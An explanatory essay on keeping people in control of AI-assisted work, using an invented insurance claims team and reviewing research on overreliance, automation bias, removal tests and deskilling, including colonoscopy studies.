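# Keeping people in control of AI-assisted work, and testing what happens when the model is removed

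## What it means for work to depend on a model

Many organisations now do part of their daily work with an AI model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text or other data and can read documents, draft replies, write code or recommend a decision. Usually a person is available to accept or correct the result. Work depends on a model to the extent that it becomes worse, slower or impossible without it. A model can become unavailable for ordinary reasons, such as a service outage, an employer's ban or a vendor retiring an old version. Engineers and psychologists studied this kind of dependence in chemical plants and cockpits decades ago, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work.

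### A claims team

A hypothetical insurer receives 600 claims a day. A model reads each file and proposes a decision, which one of 20 handlers accepts, changes or rejects. Before the insurer adopted the model, 30 handlers did the whole job themselves.

| Invented figures | Handlers | Claims closed per handler per day | Claims the team can close per day | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 30 | 22 | 660 | 3% |
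| Now, with the model | 20 | 32 | 640 | 2% |
| Now, without the model | 20 | 18 | 360 | 5% |

The *workflow* is the whole sequence of people, software and rules that turns an incoming claim into a finished decision, including the handlers, the model, the payment system and any rule about which claims go to a senior colleague. A *function* is a result that the workflow must deliver within stated limits, and a *limit* is the worst quality or longest delay at which the function still counts as delivered. This insurer has set its limits at 4% wrong decisions and a wait of ten working days. Without written limits, an insurer could not tell whether a function had failed during a bad week.

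*Reliance* means letting the model's output determine what a person does or decides. The team makes fewer mistakes with the model than it ever did without it, so a handler is mostly right to rely on its proposals. The problem is *overreliance*, which means following the model when it is wrong and the person could have known better.

A *fallback* is the person, rule, older tool or other model that takes over when the model is absent. The insurer's fallback is the same 20 handlers, working by hand. It could instead pay every small claim automatically, for example, or keep a second vendor on contract.

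### Convenience, speed, quality, function

When a model becomes unavailable, the work can lose convenience, speed, quality or the function itself. If only convenience is lost, handlers have to type letters that the model used to draft, but the letters go out on the same day and are just as good. Losing speed is more serious, because the same decisions are made later. Losing quality means that more of the decisions are wrong. The function itself is lost when the result falls outside a limit, even if everyone is still busy.

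In the invented case, the team receives 600 claims on Monday and can close 360, so 240 are left over, and another 240 on Tuesday. Nobody has yet waited ten working days, so judged on time alone, the function survives a short outage and fails in a long one. But 5% of decisions are wrong, which is over the 4% limit from the first morning. A manager would probably miss this, because the screen shows the queue but not the wrong decisions. Monday would look like a slow day, although the function had already failed by the insurer's own standard. The handlers could perhaps get back under 4% by spending longer on each claim, but the queue would then grow faster. How much speed and how much quality a team loses therefore depends partly on which it chooses to protect.

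The table also shows that the team's dependence has more than one source. The team could once close 660 claims a day without any model and can now close 360. Of the missing 300, 220 are due to the loss of ten handlers and 80 to the slower pace of the remaining 20. If training restored the remaining handlers' old pace and accuracy, wrong decisions would fall back to 3%, within the limit, but the team would close only 440 claims a day and the queue would still grow.

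### Being there and being in control

People at the claims office decide 600 claims a day, but that doesn't show that they are in charge or could carry on without the model. A person who takes part while an automated system runs is usually called a "human in the loop", even if they do very little. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement. The user of an agent has to get a task done with it and supervise it at the same time, often by approving one prompt after another.

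Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by cause and effect. When a person is in the loop, the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. When a person is *on* the loop, the process produces decisions by default, but the person can stop or change them. For example, a handler is in the loop if the claims software waits for them to click "approve", and on the loop if it pays after an hour unless they object. Switching between the two may take only one line of configuration. Neither role is enough for oversight as Baum and Laux define it. An overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A handler who approves every claim without reading it is therefore not overseeing the process, even though the software can't pay a claim without them.

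Baum and Laux go further and place oversight outside the decision chain, as a kind of switch. Real offices may not separate the two so neatly. A handler who reads the file and rejects a bad proposal is surely exercising some control, with or without a switch. Baum and Laux do allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that the roles conflict.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has to decide when a decision counts as automated, because UK law attaches safeguards to significant decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement". The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (March 2026), part of a report on automated hiring, is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. One of its cases concerns a tool that marks job applicants red, amber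 or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

The manager in this case controls some decisions and not others on the same afternoon, which shows that control belongs to particular decisions rather than to a job title. Similarly, a claims handler might challenge the model's assessment of a house fire but approve its assessments of forty cracked windscreens without checking them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) invokes a more philosophical standard, "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to people who properly understand it. Having someone in the loop is not enough to meet that standard.

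Control is also different from independence. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have formed the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. The surgeon controls the knife but depends wholly on the display. A person can therefore pass every test of control and still be unable to do the work when the model is removed.

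### Ablation, and what changes when people are in the system

The obvious way to find out how much a workflow depends on a model is to remove the model and see what changes. AI researchers call this *ablation*, a term from medicine and biology. Surgeons ablate tissue, and in the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems to see what the animals could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, borrowed the term in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of speech recognition systems but could not tell how much each one contributed. They could find out by removing a component and running the system again.

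The method needs a system that keeps running with a piece missing. Some programs don't, so researchers replace the piece with a crude substitute and compare the two. Likewise, if the insurer's staff could open a claim file only through the model, removing it would show only that work stops. With a fallback in place, the test compares the model with the fallback. For a workflow, a plainer name for the method is a *removal test*, which means taking the model out on purpose and measuring what changes.

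Ablation is less straightforward with people than with software. Deleting one module from a program leaves the code of the others unchanged, but the handlers have changed during their months with the model, and they change again when it goes. Some slow down, some skip checks, and some try harder because they know that someone is measuring. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who study professionals working with AI tools, makes the general point that such tools change the nature of the work, so that easy tasks may become difficult and difficult ones easy. It concludes that people and AI need to be tested together.

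In the invented example, adopting the model raised each handler's output from 22 claims a day to 32, a gain of 10. Removing it now would cut output by 14, to 18. That is four fewer than a handler closed before the model was adopted, whether because skills have faded, old tools have gone or newer staff never learned to do the job unaided. A removal test measures how much the team depends on the model today, not how much the model added. A vendor who quoted the 14 as the value of the product would be counting those four lost claims as a benefit.

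### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how people change in this way is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, which are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

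Taking over is hard because something has usually gone wrong by then and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average. But skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching does not stick without practice. Automation therefore takes away the routine work that kept operators in practice, while leaving them the cases that require the most practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. The claims team could likewise seem capable for years, until the handlers who remember the old way have left.

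She thought watching was worse, even though it sounds easier. Vigilance research had persuaded her that nobody can watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Even an alert operator has to check a system that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. Where the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should check them against. The claims handlers face a mild version of this problem. Alone they get 5% of decisions wrong, and their task is to catch mistakes in a process that already includes them and gets 2% wrong.

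Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training its operators. Organizations understandably budget less for this training, because the operators seldom have to step in.

Not all of this applies to office work. Bainbridge worried about the fine timing of manual control, and about the quarter to half an hour that operators spent in the control room before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a claim file can wait while someone reads it. She also said that where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically when it fails, and an insurer, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop for a day. Her arguments about unused knowledge and about checking a better decision-maker seem to apply fully to offices, and recent work still takes them up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes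 knowledge workers shifting from producing content to verifying it, Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to the people who supervise agents, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats it as a question of how much firms should invest in skills they hope not to need. Still, the 1983 paper is mostly argument, and experimenters have only recently begun to measure how fast skills fade in office work.

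### Use, misuse and disuse

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Installing automation does not determine whether or how people will use it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the terms that researchers still use to describe what people do with automation.

They define *use* as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Even a conscientious handler who has stopped looking closely is misusing the model in this sense. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, and its common cause is false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the thing they are trying to detect is. Suppose six of the day's 600 claims are fraudulent, and an alarm catches all six but also goes off for 5% of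 the honest ones. It will sound about 36 times a day, and about 30 of those alarms will be false. Handlers will soon learn to dismiss every alarm, including the six for real frauds.

Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The human role then becomes whatever the automation leaves over, and both misuse and disuse become more likely. An insurer that let ten handlers go before finding out what the other 20 could do without the model would be an example.

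Whether a team ignores or accepts the model's proposals affects what a removal test finds. A team that has quietly stopped reading them will lose almost nothing when the model is removed, which looks like resilience from outside, while a team that accepts every proposal may lose nearly everything. The same person can ignore the fraud alarm all day and approve every suggested payment. It is also questionable whether the claims office's use of the model is voluntary. A handler who must close 32 claims a day, but can close only 18 without the model, may be allowed to switch it off but could not then meet the target.

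## How people come to rely too much on a model

A claims handler who has stopped reading the files may be tired or in a hurry, or may have correctly worked out that reading them isn't worth the time. The right remedy depends on the reason. A handler who trusts the model too much is unlikely to be helped much by a longer deadline, and a warning about trusting it does little for someone with 32 claims to close by five o'clock.

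### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even evidence in plain view. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck on risky decisions. In it, merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it, even when the advice conflicted with the context or with their own interest.

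Experts also come to rely too much on a model. AI Frontiers' commentary reports a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated how worried they were about each patient, with and without an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. With the most accurate predictions, they were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were alone. With the most misleading predictions, they were 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means that they worried more about the patients who were fine than about the emergencies.

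The tool did badly on some routine cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, so the nurses knew enough to overrule it. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient. They don't think the nurses were slacking or had knowingly left the decision to the tool. If they're right, asking people to try harder won't help much. A claims handler who sees "pay $4,000" before opening the file may likewise read the file as a case for paying $4,000.

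### Rare errors and missing feedback

Claims work is more eventful than watching the displays Bainbridge described, but the model's errors are still rare. If 2% of the model's proposals are wrong, a handler who closes 32 claims a day will get a wrong one about every day and a half, with about 49 correct ones in between. After a few weeks of this, most people would stop expecting to find errors.

They may also never learn about the errors they missed, which seems to matter a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one of their four experiments, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to the fifth and last question, which was always one the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence.

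| Share of students who gave in on the last question | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Students' trust was high at first and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive and used a model that its maker has since retired, so the percentages probably don't apply to a claims office. But claims staff probably need feedback too, and they get very little of it, since customers who are paid too much seldom complain.

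### Handing over the thinking

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes two ways people use tools to save mental effort. In *cognitive offloading*, a person gives a tool a defined piece of work, such as long division, and keeps thinking about the problem. In *cognitive surrender*, the person adopts the machine's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

In one experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. Those with access were also more confident than those who worked alone,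 although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure of the harm.

Relying on a model can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films. The model used in the experiments nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for AI advice. In another, access to the advice cut correct answers from 28%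 to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on screen unrequested, which is how the claims team receives its proposals. For a handler, "I don't know" means passing the file to a senior colleague, so a model that always proposes something could reduce referrals even on claims where it has no good basis for a decision.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The results therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they will get one.

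Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that people easily accept wrong answers because they mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally. In the laboratory study reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted believable falsehoods in a chatbot's responses and logged what people did next. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those of the 77 participants who relied most on the chatbot did not read the task properly and pasted in whole paragraphs. They also accepted false statements after visibly hesitating over them, so at least some of them had noticed that something was wrong.

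### Time pressure and expectations

A handler with a target of 32 claims in an eight-hour day has 15 minutes for each. The same handler needs nearly 27 minutes to do a claim by hand, so the target leaves too little time to redo the model's work.

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure by giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle. These people solved fewer puzzles, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72% against 75%). When the researchers pooled their experiments, people in a hurry still rejected some of the wrong answers, but they were more likely to replace them with other wrong answers. A rushed handler might similarly sense that a proposal is wrong but change it to something no better.

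Expectations at work can also lead people to rely too much on a model. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, note that institutions increasingly expect their workers to use AI. AI Frontiers' contributors say that tools which performed impressively on their own also put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy them. A handler who works through a file by hand looks slow next to a colleague who clicks "approve", and no one sees the error that the slower handler prevented. Experiments on people solving puzzles alone can't capture this pressure, so there is less evidence for it than for the other causes.

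### Whether a check pays

Some overreliance requires no bias or fatigue at all. A check pays only if

error rate × cost of an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check.

Suppose that in the invented claims office a wrong decision costs $500, a careful check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $12 of a handler's time. If 2% of the model's proposals are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × $500 × 0.8 = $8 on average, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even when 3% are wrong, and when 5% are wrong a check saves $20 on average, which is $8 more than it costs.

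Now suppose the vendor improves the model, cutting its error rate from 5% to 2%. Before the improvement, the handlers checked everything and caught four in five errors, so 1% of final decisions were wrong. Afterwards they sensibly stop checking, so 2% of final decisions are wrong and twice as many errors reach customers.

Dropping the checks can make sense. With the old model, each claim cost the insurer $17, made up of $12 for the check and $5 for the errors that slipped through. With the new one it costs $10. But if an update or a new kind of claim pushes the model's error rate back up to 5%, nobody is checking, so 5% of decisions will be wrong without anyone noticing. That is above the insurer's 4% limit. The insurer therefore has a reason to pay for some checks that cost more than they save, because they show whether the error rate is above 3%. It also has a reason to consider what a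 mistake would cost on each claim, not just on average. On a house fire where a mistake would cost $5,000, the same check saves $80 even at a 2% error rate.

In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), by contrast, some users choose a cheap model that makes things up 20% of the time over a more expensive one that does so 13% of the time, and compensate by checking its output more carefully.

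The calculation so far has been for the insurer, which loses $500 when a decision is wrong. The handler spends time on the check but doesn't lose that money. If a wrong decision causes the handler trouble equivalent to losing only $50, a check is worth $2 to them, even at a 5% error rate. They will skip it, although it would have left the insurer $8 better off.

Huang and colleagues model this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, leave it to an AI, or use the AI and check the result. In their example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. A worker might be right 75% of the time by hand, at an effort cost of 1 (of which the employer bears 0.3), and be unable to spot the AI's errors.

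| How the task gets done | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 75% right | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| By an AI that is right 65% of the time | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By an AI that is right 70% of the time | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the weaker AI, the worker prefers to do the task by hand and the employer gets 7.2, but with the better AI, the worker prefers to delegate and the employer gets only 6.2. The employer loses even though the worker made no error of reasoning. In the basic version of the model, a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small improvement in the AI can move someone from one to the other. All of this depends on the worker being poor at checking. Workers who are good at it become more valuable to the employer when they get the AI.

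An employer could use penalties to get employees to check more. According to *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Huang et al., 2026), employees will check as much as they should if their expected penalty for a defect equals the damage it causes. But an insurer that audits one claim in ten would then have to fine a handler $5,000 for each $500 error it found, which no handler would accept. The paper also considers rewarding the check itself, where the employer can observe it. In the paper's model, this makes checking more common, though how much it helps depends on the worker's ability.

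Rewards have some effect on real people. When Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told people immediately whether they were right, the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Because they introduced the payment and the feedback together, it is hard to separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues gave no feedback but let people gain or lose ten cents per answer, and the share of correct answers among people with AI access rose only from 10% to 17%. Feedback may have more effect than money, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

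### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, tests whether a better tool makes people less careful. It starts from a theoretical model in which people make an effort only when the tool leaves them in enough doubt. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus for accuracy, and asked each to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

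He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups and told those with a tool how accurate it was. Each recruiter judged four applications without a tool, then eight with their assigned tool, if any, and got feedback on all twelve. The results cover only the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Group | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Followed the tool | Seconds per application |
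|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 72.3% | n/a | 20 |
| "Bad AI" | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| "Good AI" | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| "Perfect prediction" | over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The recruiters with the worse tool did one percentage point better than those with the good one. If the two tools were equally helpful, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua had also planned a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The recruiters with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher on that ten-point scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The benefit of the worse tool came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

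People have retold this as a much stronger result. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the findings "clear and striking". Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes that passage and points out that the "Good AI" group scored slightly higher than the group with no AI.

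Collins also has a more awkward objection, which is that the recruiters made the good tool's results worse by overruling it. The tool was right 85% of the time by itself, and the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. He says that on a simple prediction task like this one, it makes more sense to remove the recruiters than to try to make them more attentive. He also points out that the tools' descriptions differed in wording as well as in accuracy (one had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

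The timings look like the most solid part of the experiment, but they don't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the good tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while the "Bad AI" group took ten seconds longer. So the experiment is better evidence that people slow down when they have reason to doubt a tool than that they stop paying attention when the tool is good. Collins's remedy also has a limit, because an insurer that removed its handlers on the grounds that the model was more accurate would have no one to decide claims when the model was unavailable.

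The loss is clearer in Mollick's other example, where consultants at the Boston Consulting Group solved a business problem 84% of the time without AI and 60% to 70% of the time with it. The experimenters picked that problem because the AI would get it wrong, so the result shows how far people will follow a bad answer but doesn't measure AI's effect on consulting in general.

### When the organisation relies on the model

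A handler who relies too much on the model can still choose to check the next claim, but an organisation can take that choice away, usually without meaning to.

Overreliance often starts with staffing. The invented team can close 640 claims a day with the model and receives 600, so working at the usual pace leaves about one spare minute per claim. The insurer may want more checking, and may have a policy that requires it, but the team lost the time for it when it shrank from 30 handlers to 20. The handlers now rely on the model because there are too few of them to check more, and a training course on automation bias would not change that.

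The loss of written procedures is harder to notice. People who decide claims by hand complain when the manual is out of date. Once the model applies the rules, someone updates the model's instructions when a policy changes but leaves the manual as it was. Old software licences and spreadsheets lapse in much the same way, since dropping something that nobody has opened for a year is an easy saving.

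Turnover also makes a team more reliant on the model, even if no one's skills fade. If a fifth of the handlers leave each year and the insurer replaces them, then after three years about half of the team will never have done the job unaided. This is the later generation that worried Bainbridge. The new handlers are also less likely to recognise a strange proposal, because they have seen few claims that the model did not decide first.

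Less checking can also make the model look better than it is. If the insurer counts only the errors that its handlers report, the count falls when they stop looking, and a manager may take the lower number as a reason to cut review further. Different people usually make the decisions that save money. A head of claims sets the headcount, an IT manager cancels the licences, and a trainer drops the module on manual assessment. The office can become unable to work without the model even though none of them decided that it should. Handlers can start checking again the next day, but lost staff take much longer to replace, since hiring and training ten more handlers could take months.

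## How skills weaken with use, and what experiments have found

Without the model, each handler in the invented claims office closes four fewer claims a day than before the insurer adopted it, and handles more of them incorrectly. Lapsed software and an out-of-date manual may explain part of the drop. The rest comes from the handlers themselves, and could have at least four causes.

### Four reasons for poor unaided work

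Some handlers may have lost a skill they once had, which is called *deskilling*. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes it to long disuse. The clearest office example predates chatbots. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

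Other handlers may never have learned the skill. Someone who joined last spring may never have valued a damaged roof without a proposal on the screen. This is called never-skilling, which is also the title of an article in The Next Web.

A handler may also know how to value the roof but give up sooner. Someone used to getting an answer in seconds may find 27 minutes on one claim unreasonable and pass the file to a senior colleague after five minutes.

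Finally, a handler may have come to rely on prompts to notice problems. If the model normally highlights the line where an invoice doesn't match a photograph, people learn to look for highlights. Without the highlights, they may miss a mismatch, even though they would find it at once if a colleague told them there was one.

An error rate alone does not distinguish these causes, but a manager can often do so with a little more information. Old records show whether a handler ever did better. A rise in referrals and half-finished files suggests that people are giving up. If handlers find the mistake once they know that a file contains one, they still have the skill but had stopped looking for mistakes.

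Definitions of deskilling also differ. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines it as making worse decisions after the algorithm is removed than one would have made without ever having it. Suppose a new handler closes 18 claims a day unaided in their first month, works with AI for a year, and still closes 18 unaided, but would have reached 22 after a year of working by hand. This definition counts the handler as deskilled even though their unaided performance hasn't fallen. Randomised experiments measure deskilling in this wider sense because their comparison group never had the AI, so a gap between the groups need not mean that anyone got worse.

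### Experienced doctors and a detection aid

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Computer aids now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

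Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the aid in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the aid arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

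| | Before the aid arrived | Afterwards, aid off | Afterwards, aid on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; p = 0.009). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

Lenharo writes that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", but the study alone can't show that. All four centres adopted the aid, so the study can't separate the aid's effect from that of anything else that changed that winter.

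The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free slots to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age alone is very unlikely to explain the drop. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. Waiting-list patients may have differed in other ways, however, and for 37% of the examinations the researchers didn't know why the patient had come.

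Workload may have changed too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. However, those figures leave out screening examinations. Some of the extra work replaced screening that the doctors had stopped doing, and their total workload may have risen much less. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so nobody can tell whether they hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

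The aided results in the last column of the table are a further reason for doubt. With the aid on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors working as well as before should have reached about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even at aided examinations, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients had fewer adenomas, that would also explain some of the drop in unaided detection.

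Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones.

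Two other measures, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but this common objection seems weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure. This measure varies more from patient to patient, so a study of this size can't distinguish the drop from chance. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

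Even if the drop is real, it may not mean that the doctors lost skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues, defending the study against another criticism, also think it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills would change much over so short a period. That is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "deskilling" in their title. The doctors were also still doing almost half of the later examinations without the aid, so they had plenty of practice.

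A change in attention fits better. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detection aid was on, and a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected computer help. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that endoscopists with an aid wait for its markings instead of searching the bowel systematically. Zhou cautions that the eye-tracking result applies to doctors while the aid is running, not after it is removed.

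Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter published under the study's title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put the effort elsewhere, for example into getting a clear view of the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers mention a similar decline in pilots' manual flying, but say their own study generates a hypothesis and doesn't settle it.

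A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single Japanese centre for three years after it put an aid in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the aid to 2,356 examined without it. They classed doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the aid arrived as high detectors, and the rest as low detectors. To spot gradual changes, they kept a running total of how far results were above or below expected levels. In the unaided examinations, the high detectors kept up a higher adenoma detection rate and the low detectors showed no significant change.

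This is the reverse of the Polish pattern, where the centres with the highest rates lost most. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial of October 2025, calls the Japanese result reassuring, but notes that it comes from one centre, that no beginners took part and that the research team included people who developed the aid. The editorial also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were very experienced.

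*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors working without the aid found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the aid distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two groups may also have been less alike than the matching suggested. In either case, a steady detection rate could hide a change in what the doctors find, because one tiny adenoma counts as much as one large one.

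Neither study is strong enough to settle the question. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a newer prospective trial by Pedersen and colleagues, with endoscopists of different experience levels. That trial is worth reading alongside these two studies for anyone making decisions about colonoscopy.

### Giving up sooner

Persistence is easier to study in an experiment, because researchers can count how often people skip a question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot at the side of the screen that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants'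 pay did not depend on their answers.

| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. In all, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with it. The group without the chatbot therefore lost many more of its weakest people, which would have produced a gap between the groups even if the chatbot had no effect.

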